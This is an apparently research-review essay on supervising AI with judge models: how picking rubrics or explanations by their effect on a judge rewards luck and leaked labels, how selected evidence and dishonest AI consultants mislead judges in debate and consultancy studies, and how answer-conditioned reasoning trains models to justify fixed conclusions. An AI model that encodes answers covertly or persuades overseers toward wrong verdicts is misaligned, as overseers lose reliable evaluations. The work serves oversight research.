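The calculation changes when someone uses the gold label to choose the help, as C2 does when it keeps the strongest of 16 rubrics in each direction. Suppose the judge is undecided and each of the 16 rubrics shifts the log-odds of the gold label by a random draw from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The distribution is the same whichever answer is right, so no rubric carries any information.

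The largest of 16 such draws is about 1.77 on average. The best rubric therefore raises the judge's probability of choosing the gold label from 50% to roughly 85%, and the worst lowers it to about 15%. The apparent helpfulness depends entirely on which answer is the gold label, since the same two rubrics would swap tags if it were the other answer.

Chance alone would also fill a dataset with such pairs. With an undecided judge, an item would lack one of the two kinds only if all 16 effects had the same sign, which would happen by chance once in 32,768 items. High retention rates like C2's are therefore weak evidence that the tags track quality.

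The effect of a real rubric is presumably part luck and part real help. If every rubric also moved the judge 0.2 toward the truth, the average rubric would shift the margin by 0.2 and the best of 16 would shift it by 1.97. Luck would account for 90% of the shift that led to the tag. Averaging the effects of all 16 rubrics would give a much better estimate of how much this helper's rubrics help, though it wouldn't identify the best one.

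Running the judge again wouldn't expose every accidental effect, because some come from stable quirks. If the word "concise" always makes a judge favor the response with bullet points, the shift will repeat on every run even though it has no connection to the right answer.

### What a helper can learn from such picks

If the effects are pure noise, nothing in the text distinguishes the chosen rubrics from the rejected ones, so the helper can at best memorize the training items. If the effects come from stable quirks, the helper can learn something. For example, a criterion about digits is chosen when the response with more digits has the gold label and rejected otherwise. If the response with more digits has the gold label in 60% of the training items, the helper learns to favor that criterion, but it can't tell in advance which items are in the other 40%.

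*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher, which is a copy of the same model that also reads a worked solution. Since the student can't see the solution, the best it can do is predict the teacher's average prediction over all the possible solutions. The remaining error equals the mutual information between the teacher's output and the hidden solution, and training can't remove it.

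The same reasoning applies to rubrics selected using the gold label. If a helper is 80% sure from the two responses that A is the gold answer, imitating the selected rubrics teaches it to write rubrics that favor A 80% of the time. It learns to guess the label and to move the judge toward that guess, but it can't learn to be right more often than its reading of the item allows.

Training a model to match targets that depend on a hidden answer can also harm it. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on such targets. Its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the model referred increasingly often to a "reference solution" that was not in its input. In one answer, it began to treat its own calculation as suspect because the result conflicted with this supposed solution. In the researchers' explanation, each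 training example pulls the model toward that example's hidden solution. These pulls average to zero but don't cancel over the course of training, so the model gradually learns associations between questions and solutions.

Hossain and colleagues found a milder problem. Self-distillation improved their models by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters but by only 0.14 at 8 billion. The small teacher outperformed the student mostly where the student was failing. When continuing from partway through attempts that had originally ended in a wrong answer, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. For attempts that had ended correctly, the figures were 99% and 95%. Training mostly on successful attempts, and replacing the solution with another of the student's own attempts, beat the standard method by 3.05 points at 8 billion parameters.

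The hidden solution may not contribute much even when training succeeds. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that teachers given only the problem often matched or outperformed teachers also given the solution. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) proposes that hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from its input in use, and ranks the bare final answer as the riskiest kind.

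C2's tags depend on that kind of information, but more weakly, because the label only determines which rubrics the helper learns from.

### Convicting 60% when 30% are guilty

Someone can also bias evidence before anyone knows the truth about a particular case. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its result honestly, and the judge knows the design.

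The prosecutor's best design always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven innocent defendants. For every 100 defendants, the results are:

| Defendants | Result points to | Judge's belief in guilt | Verdict | Tag by verdict shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | guilt | from 30% to 50% | convict (right) | helpful |
| 30 innocent | guilt | from 30% to 50% | convict (wrong) | misleading |
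| 40 innocent | innocence | from 30% to 0% | acquit (right) | helpful |

The judge convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 are guilty. Without any evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times. With the evidence, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right 70 times. The prosecutor has gotten twice as many convictions as full disclosure would have produced, without making her verdicts more accurate than they would be with no evidence. He can't go further, because more false alarms would push her belief in guilt below 50% and she would stop convicting.

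Someone who tagged only the guilty cases would mark every signal for conviction as helpful and never see the 30 innocent people who were convicted on the same signal. Keeping only the examples tagged "helpful" has a similar effect, since every remaining signal for conviction is about a guilty defendant. The value of a signal depends on what the sender would have sent in all the other cases, which a tag on one case doesn't describe. A reward averaged over all cases applies to the sender's whole policy.

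Even then, the choice of reward matters. The prosecutor's evidence carries 0.28 bits of information about guilt, because a result that points to innocence is conclusive. The atlas carried almost exactly the same amount (0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits), yet it raised accuracy from 50% to 80%. A log-probability reward would be about equal for the two, while a reward for correct verdicts would be zero for the prosecutor.

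The judge in this example is hard to fool. Her average belief in guilt after the evidence has to equal her belief before it, and it does, since 60% of cases at 50% and 40% at zero average to 30%. If she wrongly thought that the investigation gave false alarms for only one innocent defendant in ten, each signal for conviction would make her 81% confident of guilt. Her average belief in guilt would then rise to 49%, even though the number of guilty defendants hadn't changed. A frozen language model that is given a rubric, but no information about how someone chose it, is closer to this mistaken judge.

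The information also has to be about the correct answer, not just the evaluator's decision. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) combines Bayesian persuasion with usable information to measure how product listings influence AI shopping agents. In over six million Etsy listings, usable information about whether GPT-5-mini would select a product rose by 0.143 bits after ChatGPT's release, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with people found little or no change in the information human readers got from the listings. The label here is the AI's own decision, so the increase measures influence on the AI, not whether it chose better products.

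### Moving the judge to the helper's own best guess

ReVeR's second stage hides the label and rewards the helper for its average result, which removes the advantage of lucky picks and one-sided pushing. The reward is still limited because it depends on the judge's final verdict and not on how the judge reached it.

Suppose a helper concludes from the responses that Algeria is probably right. As before, the worthless criterion about counting digits can move the judge as far as the one about measured areas. If the digit-counting criterion moves this judge further, rewarding correct verdicts will favor it. Either criterion makes the verdicts more accurate, and in that sense the help is informative, but the added accuracy comes from the helper's guess, which the criterion only transmits. A helper with this skill could move the judge just as easily toward a wrong answer, and a side-swap test checks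 for this.

Measures designed for explanations have the same property. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) scores an explanation by how much support it adds for a label beyond a sentence that merely restates the question and answer. An explanation of a wrong answer can score well, so they recommend using the score alongside accuracy.

### Four cells of an image

An experiment from August 2026 measured the difference between what a helper knows and what its evidence proves. It extended a 2018 experiment by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. The new version divided each image into 36 cells and showed only four to the judge, a small neural network that had to assign the image to one of ten classes. The experimenters trained the judge on randomly chosen cells and then froze it.

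They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small color photographs. For each set they also made a "whitened" version that removed the simplest statistical differences between classes. They then compared several ways of choosing the cells:

- An *oracle* took the class named by a strong classifier that had seen the whole image, and showed the four cells that made the judge most confident in that class.
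- A consultant chose the class and cells that together got the highest confidence from the judge.
- In a debate, one player claimed a class and took turns choosing cells with an opponent, who tried to lower the judge's confidence in it.

The table gives accuracy in percent with the frozen judge. The debates had four turns, and the class the first player claimed could differ from the judge's own verdict.

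| Images | Strong classifier | Judge, random cells | Judge, oracle's cells | Judge, consultant's cells | Debate, claimed class | Debate, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.2 | 60.6 | 99.2 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 89.9 |
| Digits, whitened | 99.7 | 58.0 | 99.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 75.8 |
| Clothing | 90.5 | 66.7 | 90.5 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 77.4 |
| Clothing, whitened | 97.0 | 55.6 | 96.8 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
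| Photographs | 70.9 | 39.3 | 70.2 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 42.9 |
| Photographs, whitened | 69.6 | 31.0 | 67.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 33.3 |

The oracle is a label-blind helper with a good guess, and the cells it picks raise the judge's accuracy almost exactly to that of the guess. This gain mostly reflects the strong classifier's knowledge and how easily the judge's verdict can be changed. It does not show that the right four cells contain enough evidence to identify the image. The consultant searched the same cells for the same judge, and on whitened clothing, the most convincing evidence it could find supported a wrong class about half the time. The judge did worse with that evidence than with random cells.

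The experimenters varied how hard the players searched by using *quantilizers*, which choose at random among the top-ranked options instead of always taking the best. The weakest consultant showed random cells and claimed whichever class the judge favored on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Its claims were right 94.7% of the time on whitened digits and 72.5% on whitened clothing. At full strength, the consultant's accuracy fell to 72.0% and 50.6%, and it dropped on all six sets of images, by 3.1 to 22.8 points.

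By contrast, the judge's own verdicts on five of the six sets first became more accurate as the consultant searched harder, and then less accurate. The search at first turned up clearer evidence, but with more selection it turned up cells that fooled the judge. Debate largely prevented the decline in claims, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the weakest consultant. When both players had equal strength, though, debate never beat that consultant by more than 2.9 points. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the search away from the cells that fooled the judge.

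The frozen judge failed because it treated selected cells as if they were random. People can avoid that mistake if they think about who chose the evidence. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021), 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, averaged more than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five, and who wanted the answer "longer", might reveal a 6-inch stick. If that stick had been picked at random, it would be slight evidence for "longer". But if it is the longest the contestant could show, the other four are at most 6 inches, and the average is probably around 4 inches.

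The 485 participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence reasoned this way. Weak evidence moved their average rating away from the side the contestant was arguing for, to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The average for the other 238 participants stayed at 50.1.

The image experiment also tested judges that could learn how the players chose cells. In each round, the players selected evidence to exploit the current version of the judge, and the experimenters then trained the judge on that evidence with the true class as the target. When the judge could also see the claimed class, its accuracy with a consultant was 94.4% on digits and 75.5% on whitened clothing, compared with 90.4% and 50.6% for the frozen judge. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the trained judge also had a different design and its consultant searched only 1,296 sets of cells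 per image.

With trained judges, raising the number of sets searched from 324 to 1,296 increased the accuracy of the consultant's claims on whitened clothing from 73.6% to 76.6%. The judge had learned to mostly accept the claim but to penalize claims whose evidence looked wrong, so the consultant usually did best by claiming the true class.

Debate lost its advantage once the judge was trained. Two-turn debates scored about the same as consultancy, and four-turn debates scored lower, which the experimenters couldn't explain. The results also depended on details of the rules. When the judge couldn't see the claims and the opponent was allowed to name the same class as the first player, the two often named the same class. Neither then had a reason to reveal useful cells, and the judge scored about 58% on digits, no better than with random cells.

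In another test, the experimenters hid which player had revealed each cell. When the judge also couldn't see the claimed class, hiding the source lowered its accuracy on digits from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debates and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn debates. The cells were the same kind of evidence either way, but the judge could interpret them better when it knew who had chosen them. Part of the benefit may have come from working out which class the first player was defending. When the judge could see the claim, hiding the source made little difference.

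In a further version, the players could add something like an argument by attaching a one-bit symbol to each cell, with no meaning fixed in advance. This barely changed accuracy. In the debates, 70% to 87% of the information in the first player's symbols repeated the class it had claimed, and under 2% of the information in any player's symbols concerned the true class beyond that.

A judge in the 16-rubric example would need the same kind of information. Given that someone had picked the best of 16 rubrics for one answer, it would stay at 50%, because that selection would produce a push of about 1.77 whichever answer was right. C2's final judge has a different problem, because Kawabata and Sugawara train it on the most extreme rubrics from 16 or more attempts, but in use it receives a single unselected rubric. It may therefore have learned to weigh a kind of evidence that it seldom receives.

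## When does help move the judge by giving the answer away?

The easiest way to move a judge toward the gold label is to state the label. The verdict-shift rule would tag such a statement as excellent help on nearly every item, even though it gives the judge no reason to believe the answer. Help can also convey the label indirectly, so deleting sentences such as "The answer is A" doesn't solve the problem. Most research on label leakage concerns written explanations of answers, but hints, critiques and rubrics can leak the label in the same ways.

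### Three ways to leak a label

Help can restate the label. One question in StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions, is whether the actor Chuck Norris could ride a horse. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of help for such questions. The human explanation gives *reasons*: Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. A *bare label* is the sentence "The answer is True." A *restatement* merges the question and the answer into "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." The bare label and the restatement give the answer away without supporting it.

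Wording can also correlate with the label. In the e-SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a laughing child on a swing, and the second calls them mother and daughter. The human explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." That is a real reason, but the phrase "does not imply" also tends to appear with the label "neutral", so a judge could guess the label from the phrase alone. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained one model to do this task from only the two sentences and another from only the human explanation. The first was right 91.0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

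The choice of evidence can encode the label even if no word reveals it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) built such a code for movie reviews, using explanations made of highlighted words. They highlighted the first tenth of a positive review and the second tenth of a negative one, whatever the words were. A judge that knew the code could name the label without reading the review. A helper could similarly encode the right answer in a rubric, for instance by listing accuracy first whenever response A is right and second whenever B is.

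A helper that solved the problem itself may write exactly what a leaking helper writes. EvoLM's helper, for example, had seen no label when it wrote the rubric with the answer 144. If someone had recorded a different gold label for the same question, leaked help would change with the label, but a solution would stay the same. A developer can also learn how accurate a helper is without the label from its own solutions, but not from leaked answers, which always match the label. The metrics below can't distinguish the two kinds of help, because they use only the question, the label and the finished text.

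### Four metrics on one question

Each of these metrics trains models to act as the judge. In an invented example, the judge gives "True" a probability of 40% after reading only the question about Chuck Norris. Adding the reasons raises this to 80%, the restatement to 95% and the bare label to 99%.

*Rationale Quality* (RQ), from Wiegreffe and colleagues, is the gain in accuracy on gold labels:

RQ = accuracy(question + explanation) − accuracy(question)

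All three kinds of help turn a wrong verdict into a right one, so each scores +1 on this item. RQ is very similar to the verdict-shift rule, but it uses accuracy instead of the margin, and it has no safeguard against leakage.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (LAS) comes from Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They wanted to know whether an explanation helps a judge predict the answer that a model gave, which need not be the gold label. Here we can assume that the model answered "True". LAS adds a test in which the judge reads the explanation without the question. If it still predicts the answer, the explanation counts as leaking. The metric then averages the gains separately for the two groups and gives each group half the weight:

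LAS = ½ × (average gain, leaking) + ½ × (average gain, non-leaking)

A judge who sees the bare label or the restatement without the question can still tell the answer, so both go in the leaking group. The reasons might not leak, since a judge who reads only that people can ride horses doesn't know what the question was. All three still score +1. LAS weights the two groups equally, so leaking explanations can no longer dominate the average just because there are more of them, but they still get full credit within their group.

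This was partly deliberate. Hase and colleagues did not think leakage makes an explanation bad. They estimated that human explanations leak about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E, a set of explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday life. But the metric is fragile when leakage is this common. As Pruthi and colleagues point out, it is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do. If 99 leaking explanations gain 0.4 on average and one non-leaking explanation gains 1, LAS is 0.70.

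The grouping also depends on the judge. In the LAS paper, the first three authors acted as the judge on 600 items. They could guess the answer from 428 explanations, and the trained model had missed 87 of those.

*REV*, which Chen and colleagues introduced, subtracts whatever a restatement would already convey. If r is the explanation, b the restatement and y the label, then

REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b)

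The judge here reads the restatement in place of the question. Suppose it gives "True" 86% after reading the restatement alone, 88% with the reasons added, and 99% with the bare label added. The reasons score 0.02, the bare label scores 0.14, and the restatement scores zero because it is the baseline. The restatement has already given the answer away, so the reasons can add very little, and no explanation could score above 0.15 on this item.

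*RORA* tries to remove the leak from the explanation. Jiang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They train a very simple model to predict the label from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on. A model this simple can't follow an argument, so those words are probably shortcuts. In "The answer is True", the word would be "True".
2. Another model rewrites only those words, once for each possible label. This produces "The answer is True" and "The answer is False", and both versions keep the recorded label.
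3. They train the judge on all the versions, with a penalty unless one set of predictions is the best for every version. Since "True" and "False" now appear with the same label, the judge learns to ignore them.

Deleting the words would be simpler, but the gap can also give away the answer. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb, so a blank there suggests a negation.

The RORA score compares this judge with one that reads only the question x:

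RORA = log P_invariant(y | x, r) − log P(y | x)

If the reasons still raise the judge's probability of "True" from 40% to 80%, they score log 2, or about 0.69. The bare label and the restatement leave that probability at 40%, so they score zero.

### How bare labels rank against human explanations

Jiang and colleagues ran all four metrics on StrategyQA and on ECQA, which has more careful explanations than CoS-E for the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

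| Test and metric | Human reasons | Reasons plus bare label | Restatement | Bare label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| StrategyQA, LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| StrategyQA, REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| StrategyQA, RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| ECQA, RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 |
| ECQA, LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 |
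| ECQA, REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
| ECQA, RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 |

On StrategyQA, RQ scores a sentence that merely restates the answer almost three times as high as a human explanation. LAS ranks the bare label first on ECQA, despite its adjustment. REV works well on ECQA but fails on StrategyQA. This is probably because an ECQA restatement already contains the words of the answer, while on StrategyQA the judge still has to convert the restatement into "True" or "False", and the bare label does this for it. Only RORA scores human reasons clearly above both restatements and bare labels on both tests, and adding the bare label to the reasons hardly changes their score. Even under RORA, though, an ECQA restatement scores a quarter as high as human reasons.

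REV has other weaknesses. Its judge isn't given the question, so an explanation that only repeats the question scored 0.436 in a test by Jiang and colleagues. Chen and colleagues tried sentences that contain the right answer but don't explain it. These scored 0.26 on average, compared with 1.14 for human explanations. But for a question about where to put a car near your house, "Driveways are located in cars" scored 0.43, nearly as high as the human explanation at 0.48.

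Jiang and colleagues also had people rate how much each explanation added to the question and answer. RORA's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.36 and REV's at 0.05. RORA can distinguish reasons from labels, but it doesn't check whether the reasons are true, and the raters were told to ignore factual errors. One question was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. A model that had been given the answer "True" wrote that the wall is 1,948 km long and concluded "yes". The wall is actually about ten times that long, and a 1,948 km wall starting in Los Angeles would end well short of Chicago.

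A developer could also train the helper not to leak. Hase and colleagues tried this with a reward that rises when the judge predicts the answer from the question and explanation together, and falls when it can do so from the explanation alone:

reward = α × P(answer | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × P(answer | explanation)

In one model, this reduced the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%. LAS changed significantly in only one of the four comparisons that used the more stable training method. Asking people to rate the explanations might make leakage worse, because in the ratings that Hase and colleagues collected, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the judge could guess the answer from the explanation alone.

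### Taking the explanation away before the test

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by providing explanations only during training. A *teacher* model labels some texts and highlights the words that mattered. A *student* model learns to predict the teacher's labels, either with or without the highlights. The student is then tested on new texts without highlights, so the explanations can't give away the answers during the test. An explanation counts as good if it improves the student's test score.

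The teacher here was a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative. During training, the student learned to pay more attention to highlighted words. The table shows the percentage of new reviews on which the student agreed with the teacher.

| Highlights in training | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| The position code | 82.8 | 88.3 |
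| Words the teacher attended to most | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The position code reveals every label, so it would get a perfect score in some tests that let the judge read the explanation. Here it made the student worse, because it taught the student to look at the start of a review instead of the words that express an opinion. In a similar experiment, highlights by people raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews, and the benefit shrank as Pruthi and colleagues removed more of them.

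One apparent exception was a weaker student that learned to predict the highlights as a second task. It improved from 71.1% to 77.4% with the position code, but random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain probably came from having a second task rather than from the information in the highlights.

The method also works with written explanations. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a student model saw worked examples with or without a teacher's explanations, then answered new questions alone. The explanations raised its accuracy from 55% to 61.6%.

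The results may not carry over to people. When Pruthi and colleagues ran a version with 30 crowdworkers, those who saw random highlights did best, at 75%, compared with 68% and 69% for two real methods. The differences were not statistically significant. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) takes this mismatch as a sign that the automated test doesn't reproduce the results of a study with people.

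The student test also undervalues help that is specific to one item. Telling a judge the area of Algeria is honest and useful, but it won't help with a question about Peru. A high score means the helper taught something general, but a low score could mean either that the helper gave the answer away or that its help applied to only one item.

### Explanations written with the answer in view

Some training methods show the label to the model that writes the explanation. In the best-known example, *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) have a model answer a set of questions and write out its reasoning for each. They keep the reasoning that reached the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there, a step they call *rationalization*. They then remove the hint, so the training example looks as if the model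 had reached the answer unaided. They train the model on both kinds of example and repeat the process.

The paper illustrates the hint with a multiple-choice question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The reasoning given is that the answer should be a place where grocery items go before checkout, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. This is close to a restatement. Zelikman and colleagues list a similar pattern among the model's failures, in which it argues that an option is correct because it has a property the answer must have, but doesn't explain why the option has that property.

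Rationalization still raised accuracy on everyday multiple-choice questions from 68.8% to 72.5%, though it made little difference on school math (10.1% to 10.7%). Zelikman and colleagues warn that choices between two options produce many poor explanations, and judging a pair of responses is such a choice.

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of showing the answer. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 math problems twice, first given only the problem, then also given the answer and a request for reasoning that arrives there. They kept only problems where both attempts ended correctly, then trained one copy of the model on each set of solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent on new problems.

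| Test | Trained on reasoning written without the answer | Trained on reasoning written toward the answer |
|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Olympiad qualifier (AIME) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The original model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so reasoning written without the answer did no harm, while reasoning written toward the answer lowered accuracy by 16 points. Length doesn't explain the gap, because shortening the reasoning written without the answer to the same length left accuracy at 95.0%.

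Most of the damage came from reasoning that stated the answer early. Lee and colleagues trained a model on only the 438 examples that gave the answer in the first fifth of the text, and it scored 64.2%. When they deleted the single line where each example first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of its text, the score rose to 88.8%. Learning to state the answer early hurts a model on new problems because it isn't given the answer there. The model trained on all 935 examples written toward the answer wrote longer solutions on the test than the one trained on blind reasoning, and it failed to reach an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. The model trained only on the 438 early-answer examples failed to do so on 15.4%.

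The instruction mattered more than whether the model saw the answer. When the model saw the answer but had to derive the result before stating it, the trained copy scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Under the verdict-shift rule, a helper that sees the label and earns reward for moving a judge toward it gets the same kind of instruction that did the harm.

These losses are consistent with STaR's gains. Zelikman and colleagues started with a weak model that had no other way to learn from the problems it failed. Similarly, one of the weaker models in the newer experiments scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on reasoning written toward the answer, and 89.7% after training on reasoning written without it. Training on leaked answers can be better than no training for a model with much to learn. For Qwen3-8B, however, giving the answer only on failed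 problems, as in STaR, still lowered the score by 4 points.

Telling the model to hide the answer doesn't fix this. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly written reasoning depends on an answer its author could see. They counted shared words, and they measured how much easier the answer becomes to predict from the reasoning. They also calculated how much more certain the model is about each next word when it can see the answer:

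average of [H(next word | question, text so far) − H(next word | question, answer, text so far)]

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An instruction not to reveal the answer reduced the shared words but increased this last measure. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, much as people told not to think of something keep thinking of it. A better method was to have the model first write an abstract plan, with steps like "calculate the ratio" but no values, and then fill it in. Training on reasoning produced this way improved results by up to 10 points over the instruction to hide the answer.

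A filter that looks for the label's words would therefore let through the reasoning that depends most on the label. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) even describes deliberately creating a model with bad habits by showing it the answer. The training prompt gives the correct answer and asks for "plausible reasoning", and the resulting model justifies conclusions fixed in advance.

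### Is leakage harmless if the label is true?

Giving the answer away can reasonably count as legitimate help. If a claim about Chuck Norris is true, then "The answer is True" is accurate, and a judge who believes it reaches the right verdict. Good explanations usually give the answer away too, because readers can infer the conclusion from an argument that establishes it, so penalizing all help that does this would also penalize proofs.

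This seems right for a single verdict, but in training the developer already has the label, so the verdict on a labeled item has no value of its own. Training is useful for what the models learn to do on items without labels. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, every example ended with a true answer, and the trained model still lost 16 points. It had learned to write toward an answer it already had, without practicing how to find one.

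That evidence is about models that solve math problems. The same models scored no lower on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, which are arguably closer to picking the better of two responses. However, Lee and colleagues trained only on math and code, so this doesn't show that leaked explanations of multiple-choice answers would be harmless.

For judges, the most direct evidence comes from Wiegreffe and colleagues, who trained a judge on questions with explanations written by people who knew the right answers. They then gave the judge explanations from a model that had seen only the questions. The table shows its accuracy in percent, alongside that of a separate judge that never saw explanations.

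| What the judge reads | e-SNLI | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 91.0 | 69.2 |
| Question and human explanation | 98.7 | 90.4 |
| Question and explanation from a model without the label | 89.3 | 57.1 |

With human explanations, the judge for CoS-E scored 21 points higher than one with no help. When the explanations came from an author who didn't know the answer, it scored 12 points lower than the judge with no help. It had learned to follow explanations because that always worked in training. A judge that had learned to check them could have ignored the bad ones and stayed near 69%. The generated explanations were probably also worse in other ways, so leakage may not account for the whole drop. But the judge's failure to discount them is what one would expect if its training explanations gave the answers away.

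Choosing help by its effect can create the same problem even if the helper never sees a label. Suppose a helper can't tell which of two responses is better, so it guesses, writing "A is more accurate" in half its rubrics and "B is more accurate" in the other half. If the developer keeps only the rubrics that moved the judge toward the gold label, nearly every remaining rubric will name the right response. A judge trained on those rubrics can score almost perfectly by following the guesses, just as it could with leaked labels.

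C2 has a partial safeguard, because its judge also trains on the misleading rubric for each item. Following every rubric would produce the wrong verdict half the time, so the judge has to tell helpful rubrics from misleading ones. It could do this by checking the criteria against the responses, which is what the developer wants. But it could also decide on its own which response is better and label any rubric that disagrees "misleading". Both strategies can earn the full reward in training, but a judge that uses the second gets no help from the rubric on an item it can't already solve.

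## Do judges become more accurate as their advisers become more persuasive?

The tag "helpful" doesn't show how far the same helper could have moved the judge toward the wrong answer. Experiments on consultancy and debate do show this, because experimenters assign advisers to both right and wrong answers and can measure how often an adviser persuades the judge separately from how often the judge is right. Researchers call a consultant *honest* when its assigned answer is right and *dishonest* when it is wrong, although the consultant doesn't choose the answer.

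### Equally persuasive on either side

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In the consultancy sessions, each person gave an answer, questioned a consultant over three rounds and then answered again. The consultant was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. The table pools the sessions by whether the consultant's side was right.

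| Consultant | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Dishonest | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |
| All | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Honest consultants raised judges' accuracy by 22 points, but the same model lowered it by more than 23 points in the dishonest sessions. Someone who looked only at the honest sessions would conclude that the model was excellent help. A developer who keeps the help that moved a judge toward the gold label is in much the same position.

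The consultant's influence also depended little on whether it was honest. Before the consultation, judges agreed with 62% of the honest consultants and 39% of the dishonest ones, a gap of 23 points. Afterward they agreed with 84% and 63%, a gap of 21. Agreement rose by about the same amount in both cases, so any link between the judges' final verdicts and the truth already existed before the consultation.

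### Early experiments with people

The first studies of this kind, in 2022 and 2023, used human advisers. The questions came from QuALITY, which tests reading comprehension of long texts, mostly science fiction stories.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers to questions about stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short passages from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, which was too little time to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages chosen for both answers, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments.

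Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments brought no benefit. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments failed because the writers worked independently, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case. But in a follow-up, the same group added a second turn to the debate and again found no benefit.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a positive result after making several changes. They hid the story from the judge, who could read only what the advisers quoted. Their advisers were more skilled, since 12 of the 19 participants were on New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. They also ran the same protocols with GPT-4 as the adviser.

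| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The 10-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but Michael and colleagues added the consultancies partway through, so the two sets of sessions had different mixes of participants. With GPT-4, they found no difference between the protocols.

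Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4, judges were right more often when the consultant was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%), because GPT-4 defended wrong answers so clumsily that judges could tell they were wrong. Judges must have been right more than 74% of the time with honest humans (about 88% if honest and dishonest consultants were equally common), so a developer who looked only at honest consultants would wrongly rank humans above GPT-4. Across honest and dishonest consultants together, judges were slightly more accurate with GPT-4, though that difference could be chance.

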